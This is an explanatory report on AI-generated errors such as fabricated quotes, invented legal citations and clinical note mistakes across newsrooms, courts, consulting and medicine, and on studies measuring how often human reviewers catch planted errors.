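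Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the site, took full responsibility in a statement that appears in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental tool to pull exact quotes from the blog for his outline. The tool wouldn't process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes and used it as a quotation without checking it against the blog.

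In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh had instead guessed that a chatbot failed to open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and made up something plausible. Edwards's account is more direct evidence, but in either case searching the blog for the quoted sentences would have exposed the problem in seconds.

Ars Technica's editor said the site banned AI-generated material unless it was clearly labeled and included for demonstration. That rule covered what the site published, but it didn't clearly cover a reporter who used AI to prepare notes and believed he was writing the article himself. The later ban on extracting quotes with AI closes this gap.

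Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, repeatedly made a similar mistake. He used three chatbots to summarize reports for his blog about journalism, then presented phrases from the summaries as quotes. A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC found quotes he couldn't verify in 15 of the blog's 53 posts. Tobitt reports that Vandermeersch himself had noticed invented quotes in two articles in late 2025 but hadn't corrected them.

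A journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarize expert quotes from an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and invented the results. The paper removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotes. Its editor-in-chief said the journalist had broken two rules, one against letting AI write articles and one requiring a person to process whatever the tools produce.

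All four writers used AI for tasks such as finding, extracting or summarizing material, then published the AI's wording as direct quotations without checking it against the source.

### Facts that nobody looked up

In July 2025, the *Wisconsin State Journal* ran a front-page story in its Sunday edition about plans to redevelop part of downtown Madison. An editor at another Wisconsin newsroom told CJR that AI had invented a business owner, the business and a quote. The story also had false details about the plans. The paper took it down later that day, published a newly reported version and fired the reporter, Audrey Korte.

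The newspaper blamed "unauthorized" use of AI. But Shreiner reports in *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* that Korte used Microsoft's Copilot, which the newspaper's owner, Lee Enterprises, had installed on her work computer. Korte said she had received no training and no written AI policy. Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor who advises newsrooms on AI, told Shreiner it was fair to expect a journalist to know some basic things, but that the organization had given its staff no clear guidelines.

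Both points seem right. A reporter doesn't need an AI policy to know that she should confirm a source exists. But a clear policy would have told her and her editors which kinds of AI output might be in her draft. An editor who knew that a local business in the draft came from Copilot could have searched for its name or phoned it.

More people had handled the summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times*, which recommended nonexistent books and attributed them to real authors. The list was part of "Heat Index", a 64-page supplement published on May 18, 2025. The freelancer Marco Buscaglia had written it for King Features, a company that sells material to newspapers. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also printed the list.

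King Features said it had a strict policy against AI-generated content and that Buscaglia hadn't disclosed his use of AI. He told 404 Media that he sometimes used AI for background and always checked the material, but hadn't checked it this time. Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025) quotes that admission and credits a book podcaster with noticing the list first. The supplement also had an article on hammocks that cited a professor's paper in a named journal, but a search of the journal found nothing by her.

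The *Sun-Times*'s owner had not reviewed the supplement either. Its spokesman said the company had never reviewed such inserts, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher (quoted in Willison, 2025). The *Sun-Times* relied on its supplier to check the material, and the supplier relied on the freelancer to follow its ban. The paper now requires bought-in material to meet its own editorial standards and identifies who produced it.

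Buscaglia's workload gave him a reason to skip checks. Capitol Fax's *The Atlantic takes a look at the Sun-Times AI fiasco* (2025) quotes him telling *The Atlantic* that people who wanted so much content knew he couldn't write "48 stories or whatever it's going to be". He still accepted the work, but a buyer that wants that many articles from one person can guess that he will take shortcuts.

*Politiken*, another Danish newspaper, has its own, safer fact-box generator, which draws on the paper's archive. But for a feature about an author in May 2025, someone used an open AI tool instead, and the fact box listed wrong prizes and books. The editor-in-chief said nobody had checked it. In the correction published with the online article, the paper said instead that the errors arose while staff were testing tools based on the archive, but it also admitted that the required human check wasn't carried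 out properly.

### Errors that got past editors and tests

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of what is real, went through five rounds of editing over 15 months, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. It still contained 26 faulty quotes, including invented ones (Rosenbaum, 2026). Rosenbaum had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and said so in the acknowledgments.

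Five days after publication, a *New York Times* reporter asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quote attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The reporter also flagged a quote attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. Rosenbaum believes AI altered some genuine quotes while he was using it to edit.

During editing, he and his editors had found dead links, false reference numbers and quotes with no source. The remaining quotes read well and looked complete. Editors can improve a sentence many times without asking whether the person quoted ever said it, so the number of editing rounds is a poor measure of how many facts anyone verified. Comparing the book's more than 400 citations with their sources would have taken about 33 hours at five minutes each.

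In November 2022, the technology site CNET began using AI to draft short articles explaining financial topics. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After outsiders found factual errors in one article, CNET checked the rest and corrected 41 of the 77, or 53%. Outlets rarely audit everything they have published with a tool, but this case is now mostly of historical interest because the system dates from 2022.

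CNET's editor said, however, that only a small number of the articles needed substantial correction, and that other problems included transposed numbers, incomplete company names and vague wording. CNET didn't publish a similar audit of articles written without AI. Still, its editors had handled every draft before publication, and checking company names and numbers against their sources would have caught some of these errors.

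The *Sacramento Bee* has had smaller errors in articles made with an AI tool from its owner, McClatchy. Some evening roundups mixed up the days of the week, according to CJR. An editor also changed one article after it ran because readers couldn't tell which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement, though McClatchy said journalists had reviewed the article before publication. Attribution is harder to check than a day of the week because an editor has to go back to the original account of what each witness said.

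*The Daily Beast* calls its 150-word news summaries "cheats", and it ran an experiment in which AI wrote them. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. Texts this short are among the easiest to check for false statements against a source. But they appeal to publishers because they are quick to produce, and a careful check could take longer than writing the summary.

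*The Washington Post* tested a tool it was developing to make AI-generated podcasts, and the tests caught its failures. The podcasts were tailored to each listener, so journalists couldn't realistically hear every version first. In three rounds of testing, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed, according to Semafor's *‘Iterate through’*. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, which raised the figures, but the internal review also concluded that further small changes to the tool's instructions were unlikely to help much.

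The company's product team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, labeled as unfinished. Staff then reported mispronunciations and misattributed and invented quotes. A rule that relaxes checking after a successful test doesn't help if managers can release a tool that failed the test.

### Fake freelancers and broken bans

Some outlets have unknowingly published AI text because they were deceived about the writer's identity, which they had failed to check. *Wired* and *Business Insider* were among several that removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard" in 2025. These cases are little help in deciding which tasks to delegate, since the editors thought they were buying a person's work.

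*Wired* had become suspicious of Blanchard because of an unusual payment request. It admitted that her story hadn't had a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. The *Mississippi Free Press* caught another fake columnist in 2026 because the name on the invoice didn't match the byline. Its opinion editor said the column itself hadn't seemed unusual.

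Editing the text doesn't necessarily expose a fake author. The Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) removed an article by "Daniel Robson" after it couldn't resolve concerns about his identity. Its editor had worked with him on the piece for nearly a month and had trusted him partly because other Canadian outlets had published him. In September 2026, *Science* removed an article by someone impersonating a real journalist, though it had found no specific errors in it. Two of the quotes came from other writers' published articles.

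Such cases also undermine the argument that a text is safer when a named person is responsible for it. Nobody can hold an invented author to account, so the editor who accepted the work has to answer for it. The *Ottawa Citizen*, which had published Robson three times, now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person.

In March 2026 the Australian news site Crikey took down four articles by a former political adviser who had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and improve some phrases. Its editor said the articles were removed because they broke the site's ban on AI, and she cited no factual errors. She admitted that Crikey hadn't sent the writer its guidelines.

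That July, *Marie Claire Australia* published an article about a film that included a chatbot's comment on its own rewrite. The reporter had left the comment in by mistake. The publisher said its policy allowed using AI to refine wording. A count of broken rules would therefore include Crikey's articles, which had no reported errors, and leave out an obvious mistake at *Marie Claire*.

### Whether the errors were cheap to check

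All eight cases in the table involve something a person could look up, such as a quote, a business or a book title. In six of them, the writer or the outlet acknowledged that someone had skipped a required or obvious check. The exceptions are Rosenbaum's book, where editors did a lot of other work, and the *Wisconsin State Journal*, where it isn't clear what the editors checked.

This supports the earlier point that an easy check helps only if people do it every time. A stricter ban might have helped Ars Technica, but King Features already had a strict one. In several of these newsrooms, spending a few minutes checking the source would have helped more than adding another rule.

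But the pattern partly reflects how people discover errors. Iris found the false Poilievre quote by making the comparison that the reporter had skipped. Errors that a newsroom could easily catch are also easy for readers, rivals and the people misquoted to catch, so they are more likely to become known.

Suppose newsrooms publish 100 invented quotes and 100 misleading omissions, and outsiders find 20% of the quotes and 1% of the omissions. The public record would contain 20 invented quotes and one omission. Anyone studying it would conclude that about 95% of AI errors are invented quotes, when the true figure is 50%.

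Some errors that are harder to spot have come out, usually because the right person happened to read the text. The Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* published an AI-written list of the best Dutch books of 2024 that got plots wrong. Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed because he had written one of the books. A *New York Times* reader recognized language from a *Guardian* review in a freelancer's book review. The freelancer then admitted that an AI tool had added it to his draft. An editor who hadn't read the novel or the *Guardian* review could easily have missed either problem.

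The cases are good evidence that newsrooms skip cheap checks, and weak evidence that cheap checks would catch most AI errors.

### Errors and sound articles that nobody counts

Outlets also correct some errors without saying that AI caused them. *Harper's Bazaar* first told Heerma van Voss only that the article had contained factual errors, then republished it without answering his questions about AI. After a Dutch news organization asked, the magazine's publisher admitted that AI had been used.

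People who are misquoted may not know it, especially if they have no press office. In 2024 a reporter at the *Cody Enterprise*, a Wyoming newspaper, published AI-assisted stories with invented quotes, including some attributed to the state's governor. The governor's staff learned of his invented quotes only when a reporter from a rival paper called, according to Fortune (2024).

Journalists can more easily notice when someone misquotes them. The media site Mediaite's newsletter One Sheet, which summarized other media newsletters, gave the journalist Lachlan Cartwright an award for a story he hadn't written. Another newsletter, Status, found more than half a dozen cases where One Sheet's author appeared to have invented stories. Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors* reports that the author, who said he used AI only in a "limited way", was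 suspended.

The number of sound AI-assisted articles is also unknown, and it could be very large. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* reports that one editor at *Fortune* has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories, and that such stories brought in nearly 20% of the magazine's web traffic in the second half of 2025. A handful of scandals would be a much lower rate among hundreds of thousands of articles than among a few hundred.

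The few available totals can't settle the question. *Business Insider* had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories under human editors, with one minor correction, when Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* appeared. CNET corrected 53% of its AI articles, and NRC found doubtful quotes in 28% of Vandermeersch's posts. CNET began its audit because outsiders had found errors, so its correction rate may be higher than a typical newsroom's.

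These figures also don't show how often journalists make mistakes without AI. Cyca, who opposes using AI in journalism, recalls that the *Times* has called Vancouver Island "Victoria Island" at least three times. She also edited a story that needed a correction because an official press release had given the wrong size for a protected area. A fair comparison would have the same people check random samples of articles written with and without AI against their sources.

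## Failures in law, consulting and medicine

Courts leave a better public record of AI errors than newsrooms do. When a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the other side has a reason to check the citation, and the judge often describes the problem in a written order. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected these decisions since April 2025.

### The Charlotin database

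Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that someone had relied on fabricated material. The material is usually a fake citation, but can also be a false quote or a misdescribed case. An opposing party's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. A listed case may have ended with only a warning.

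The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's page gave 1,455 on May 17, 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, recorded 2,184 on October 10. The total was 2,334 by late November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

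New decisions seem to be arriving more slowly. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. These total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. Since the list had only 712 in late December, more than 200 older decisions apparently reached Charlotin late. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way, so the real decline may be smaller.

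Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, had cited his database and written that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

The database can't show how common fabrication is, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Its coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. US decisions make up 1,492 of the 2,184 in Vaquill's count.

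Stanford researchers estimated how many of 127,518 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, showed signs of AI help in four county courts. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share among complaints filed by lawyers rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. Over the same period, database entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in a year to 361 in a little over nine months. Fabrications therefore seem to have grown faster than AI use, but judges have also become more alert to them, and one county's complaints are a poor guide to briefs across the country.

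### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, used the database to study the lawyers involved. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she examined 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. The filings came from 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers.

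Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would appear often in any list of lawyers' mistakes. The 90% figure doesn't show how much more likely a small firm is than a large one to file an invented case. Small firms may plausibly be at higher risk, because a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to read the draft. But two of the firms in the sample had more than 1,000 lawyers each.

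Only 34 of the cases included the name of an AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, products from the legal publisher Westlaw in six, and products from its rival LexisNexis in three. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of 587 American entries involving lawyers. Roughly 30 to 40 of those 117 listed a product sold to lawyers.

### Why nobody looked up the cases

Anyone can check in a minute or two whether a court case exists. The nonprofit Free Law Project has a free lookup page, and software developers can use its database of more than 18 million citations to check a whole brief at once, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Invented cases are the best-documented AI failure in any profession, even though few outputs of a text generator are easier to verify.

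Made-up case citations, like the newsroom errors, are well documented partly because they are easy to verify. Once an opposing lawyer has searched for a case and found nothing, there is little left to argue about. Scientists also cite sources that don't exist, but this gets far less publicity, and no opposing lawyer gains from finding a bad reference in a scientific paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 didn't exist. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

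Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, thin staffing and personal problems to explain why lawyers file invented cases. Time pressure is a good explanation for not reading the cases, but a weaker one for not checking that they exist. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes 20 minutes to read, reading them takes ten hours, while looking them up might take half an hour.

Some lawyers trusted a product because a legal publisher sold it. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania penalized a lawyer over eight fake citations from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026). In April the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and warned that tools from trusted providers can still make errors. But products sold to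 lawyers account for only about a third of the entries that name a tool, so trust in them can't explain most of these failures.

In other cases, each lawyer assumed that someone else had checked. Court findings support this explanation directly, because judges ask who did what and the lawyers have to answer. But it can't apply to lawyers who work entirely alone, who make up half of Pfefferkorn's sample.

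Confidence may also contribute to these failures, because a lawyer who already knows the law on a point may see the citation as a formality. One lawyer told a Mississippi court that her statements of law were correct even though the cases she cited for them were fake. The judge gave her no credit for this and quoted an Alabama ruling that leniency would encourage "lawyers who are already confident in their legal conclusion" to use AI without checking it.

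People without a lawyer, who make up most of the American entries, often don't know that AI can invent a case or how to look one up. New York judges have spared them large fines, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

Lawyers can also encounter AI text without using a chatbot. A senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court in 2026, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s report, in which two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". A policy on approved AI tools could easily omit search engines, but a rule requiring lawyers to read every case they cite would cover them.

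No single explanation fits all these cases. The failures seem to have come more from skipped checks than from difficult ones, as in the newsroom cases. The lawyers who skipped checks usually had someone or something else to rely on.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

Looking up the cases a brief cites catches only the invented ones. A brief can also cite a real case for a point it doesn't make, or a case that a higher court has since overturned. Hicks recommends reading the cited cases carefully to catch misdescriptions, and using a citator, which tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision, to catch outdated cases. Weak arguments are even harder to detect, because only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute can tell when a brief concedes too much.

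In January 2026, a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* filed a brief that he had revised with AI, and his opponents found invented quotations in it. He filed a correction the next day, but he had only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake in it. The judge pointed out that *Perconti* is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle (Will, 2026). *Perconti* is a real case from the right court, so confirming that it existed would not have revealed the error.

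False quotes and misstatements of law may be replacing invented cases. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes these forms. If this shift is real, the count in Charlotin's database may be falling partly because the newer errors are harder to notice and prove.

Tests give some idea of how often legal research tools err, but the best-known result is old. The Stanford study found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in 2024 products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. It appeared in a journal in 2025, and UNC Law Library was still giving its figures as current in June 2026, but they are weak evidence about the tools a lawyer can buy today.

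In a newer test, the legal AI company Harvey evaluated whole briefs written by AI. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Harvey sells tools of this kind, so it has little reason to exaggerate their faults. The cases in those briefs were real, so a citation lookup would not have flagged them.

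The older and newer results measure different things, so they can't show how much the error rate has fallen. They do suggest that a law firm should spend less of its review time checking whether cases exist, which software can do, and more checking whether the cases support the argument.

### How courts divide the blame

An AI error can get through because no rule required a check, because someone ignored the rule, or because someone checked and missed the error. In American courts, the cause has rarely been a missing rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law. Rule 11 is decades older than ChatGPT, and Florida's new filing requirement spells out part of what it already implies.

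The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and they cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had persisted instead of admitting the mistake. They broke an existing rule, though in 2023 a lawyer could still plausibly claim not to know that AI invents cases.

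By 2026 judges no longer accepted that excuse. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases. The city's filings contained four and its opponent's contained two. Judge Sharion Aycock's court discovered the fakes itself when it couldn't find the cases.

On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the briefs, and a local lawyer was responsible for the conduct of the case under the court's rules. Each brief carried both lawyers' signatures, but nobody had checked its citations. Neither local lawyer knew that AI was involved. One had discussed the drafts. The other hadn't seen the filings beforehand and had earlier allowed his colleague to add his signature to documents he hadn't read.

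The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a firm that required its lawyers to verify AI output. The judge found that she also knew her research software wasn't designed to cover Mississippi. The lead lawyer on the other side worked alone and had no AI policy. She said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but the judge didn't believe her. All four lawyers broke Rule 11, and the partner also broke her firm's rule. These were failures of compliance, because the lawyers hadn't checked the citations.

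Other courts have treated lawyers who sign someone else's work differently:

| Ruling | Lead lawyers | Local lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, June 2026 | Fines of $2,500 and $3,500, and a two-year ban from the court | $1,000 each, and removal from the case |
| Pennsylvania, January 2026 | $4,000, paid to a legal charity | Must share his firm's new AI policy with other lawyers |
| Delaware federal court, 2026 | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | No fine |

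Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) describes the Pennsylvania penalties. The Delaware judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer, who was not fined, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

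Sparing the local lawyer is fair if blame should depend on control, because a lawyer with an hour to read a brief can do less than the one who wrote it. But he could have refused to sign, and if courts reliably accept late delivery as an excuse, local lawyers will have less reason to ask for drafts early. The Mississippi approach still punishes them less than the people who used the AI, but it gives them a stronger incentive to read, since Aycock warned about the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

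Courts must also decide whether to punish the firm. Brinsa reports that the lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI tool he used. A junior lawyer and a paralegal were responsible for checking the citations, and he filed the brief without verifying them himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training.

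In November 2026 the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. She excused the firm because of its policy and training. In this case both the check and compliance failed, because the junior staff's review didn't remove the errors and he didn't repeat the review.

The Delaware firm avoided a penalty because it had good policies, while the Mississippi partner's own policy counted against her because she had ignored it. That gives firms a strong reason to write rules and train people. But neither policy kept invented law out of a brief, and a judge who excuses a firm for having a policy may weaken its incentive to check whether anyone follows it.

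The fines are small. Vaquill puts the median at $3,000 among entries for American lawyers that record an amount, including payments of the other side's fees. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, looking up every case in a brief costs $30 (six minutes with good software), and reading the important ones costs $600 (two hours). A $3,000 fine alone justifies the lookup if the lookup has more than a 1% chance of preventing it, but justifies the reading only if the reading has more than a 20% chance. Small fines can therefore give lawyers enough reason to check that cases exist, but not enough to read them.

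Lawyers also face suspension, lost clients and embarrassment, and courts sometimes order much larger payments, which totaled more than $110,000 in one Oregon case. Public exposure doesn't always change a lawyer's habits. Two months after apologizing at the Mississippi hearing, the lawyer who worked alone filed two more documents with invented authorities, in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

The clients also suffered for their lawyers' mistakes, though neither had chosen to skip the check. Aycock had canceled the trial set for March 2026, and her order gave both sides 60 days to find new lawyers.

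### A consultant's report with invented sources

Readers of consulting reports rarely have a reason to check each reference. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published Deloitte Australia's review of the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the field, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quote from a court judgment.

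In the corrected version, released that October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It repaid the final installment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

That reassurance resembles the Mississippi lawyer's argument that she had stated the law correctly even if the cases she cited were wrong. Rudge noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims hadn't rested on any particular source. Readers can't judge whether the recommendations are sound without knowing what evidence the consultants had when they wrote them.

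Deloitte's staff probably didn't follow the rules, since searching for each title would have exposed the fakes, but the firm hasn't said publicly which checks they carried out. The rules were also weak on disclosure. The first version didn't mention AI, so the department's officials had no warning to check the references especially carefully.

The refund covered only part of the fee, and the department still had to deal with the damage to a report on how it treats vulnerable people. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) reported similar faults in a publication from KPMG, one of Deloitte's main rivals.

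### Errors in clinical notes

The notes that AI scribes write for doctors have a different pattern of errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a British company that makes an AI scribe.

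The clinicians found unsupported statements in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%. They also found 1,712 omissions, equal to 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They rated 44% of the unsupported statements and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

A single unsupported statement was more likely to be dangerous than a single omission, but omissions caused more of the danger overall. The notes had about 84 major unsupported statements and 286 major omissions, or roughly four major errors for every five notes. Some of the notes were generated with deliberately varied instructions that performed badly, and the models are now old, so a current AI scribe may do much better.

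These numbers measure the tool's error rate in drafts that a doctor had not yet corrected, so they don't show that a rule or a check failed. Clinicians in England still have to approve each note, which gives them a chance to fix both kinds of error. If a mistake survives, the signed note doesn't show whether the doctor signed without reading it, which is a failure of compliance, or read it and missed the mistake, which is a failure of the check.

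Opposing counsel and the judge can catch an invented case in a lawyer's filing. Errors in a medical note are harder to catch, because usually no second reader has a reason to doubt the note, and the next doctor to read it wasn't present at the visit.

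## Do reviewers catch the errors?

Three of the four kinds of rule depend on a person noticing what the text generator got wrong. Published failures can't show how often people notice, because most missed errors are never discovered. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors.

Many of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, traces the idea to research on aviation. The review suggests that fluent, confident text could strengthen the bias, but it found no study that tested this directly.

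### How often people follow wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people logic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on seven puzzles each. Of those people, 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give a wrong answer about half the time. These participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

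In Shaw and Nave's study, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They were more confident than people without one (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI answer with little scrutiny.

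The 79.8% figure overstates how persuasive the chatbot was, because its wrong answers were ones people are already tempted to give to these puzzles. Some people would have given them without the chatbot. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. Nobody had asked these people to check anything, so they weren't reviewers. Shaw himself, quoted in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, cautioned that controlled puzzles don't give a complete picture of how people use AI.

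Even doctors trained in AI followed its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

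Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, graded the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

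These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted gap on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

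### Measured catch rates

Participants in other studies had to judge a finished output, which is closer to a reviewer's job. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients containing planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, covers people who corrected clinical notes made by speech recognition.

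| Study | What people judged | Share of errors they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | A chatbot's answers to logic puzzles | 20% |
| Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues | AI-drafted messages to patients | About 25–33% |
| *EduPanel* | AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% |
| *For the record* | Notes made by speech recognition | About 88% |

The last figure is an estimate based on the rate of clinically significant errors, which fell from 63.6% before review to 7.8% after. It is probably so high because speech recognition errors, unlike most of a text generator's, often make no sense in their sentence, so a reader can notice them without going back to the audio.

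Large errors are easier to catch than small ones. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of errors when the AI rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They also objected to 10% of correct ratings. Even when they recognized a bad AI rating, they often left their own rating unchanged, so an organization can't assume that a reviewer who has doubts will act on them.

Doctors did better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial in which general cardiologists worked with a medical AI system. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They identified most of the fabrications, and their assessments with AI had fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% leaves out any fabrications they didn't notice, because it comes from their own reports.

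In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries with 90 errors, an editor who caught 80% of the errors would miss 18, while one who caught 30% would miss 63. At very high stakes, the cost comparison favored delegation with a check only if the reviewer caught more than 80% of errors. In the table, only the people correcting speech-recognition notes caught that many.

### Whether better tools make people less careful

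In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, spent less time on each résumé, and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically.

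Later studies support part of this result, that people rely too heavily on a tool that is usually good. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues included one task they had chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that task, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

But a good tool usually still improves the final result. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes reviews in which clinicians with a language model did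 better on average than clinicians alone, though the effect varied widely and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. These studies compare AI with no AI, so they don't rule out Dell'Acqua's stronger claim that a better tool can lead to worse decisions than a poorer one.

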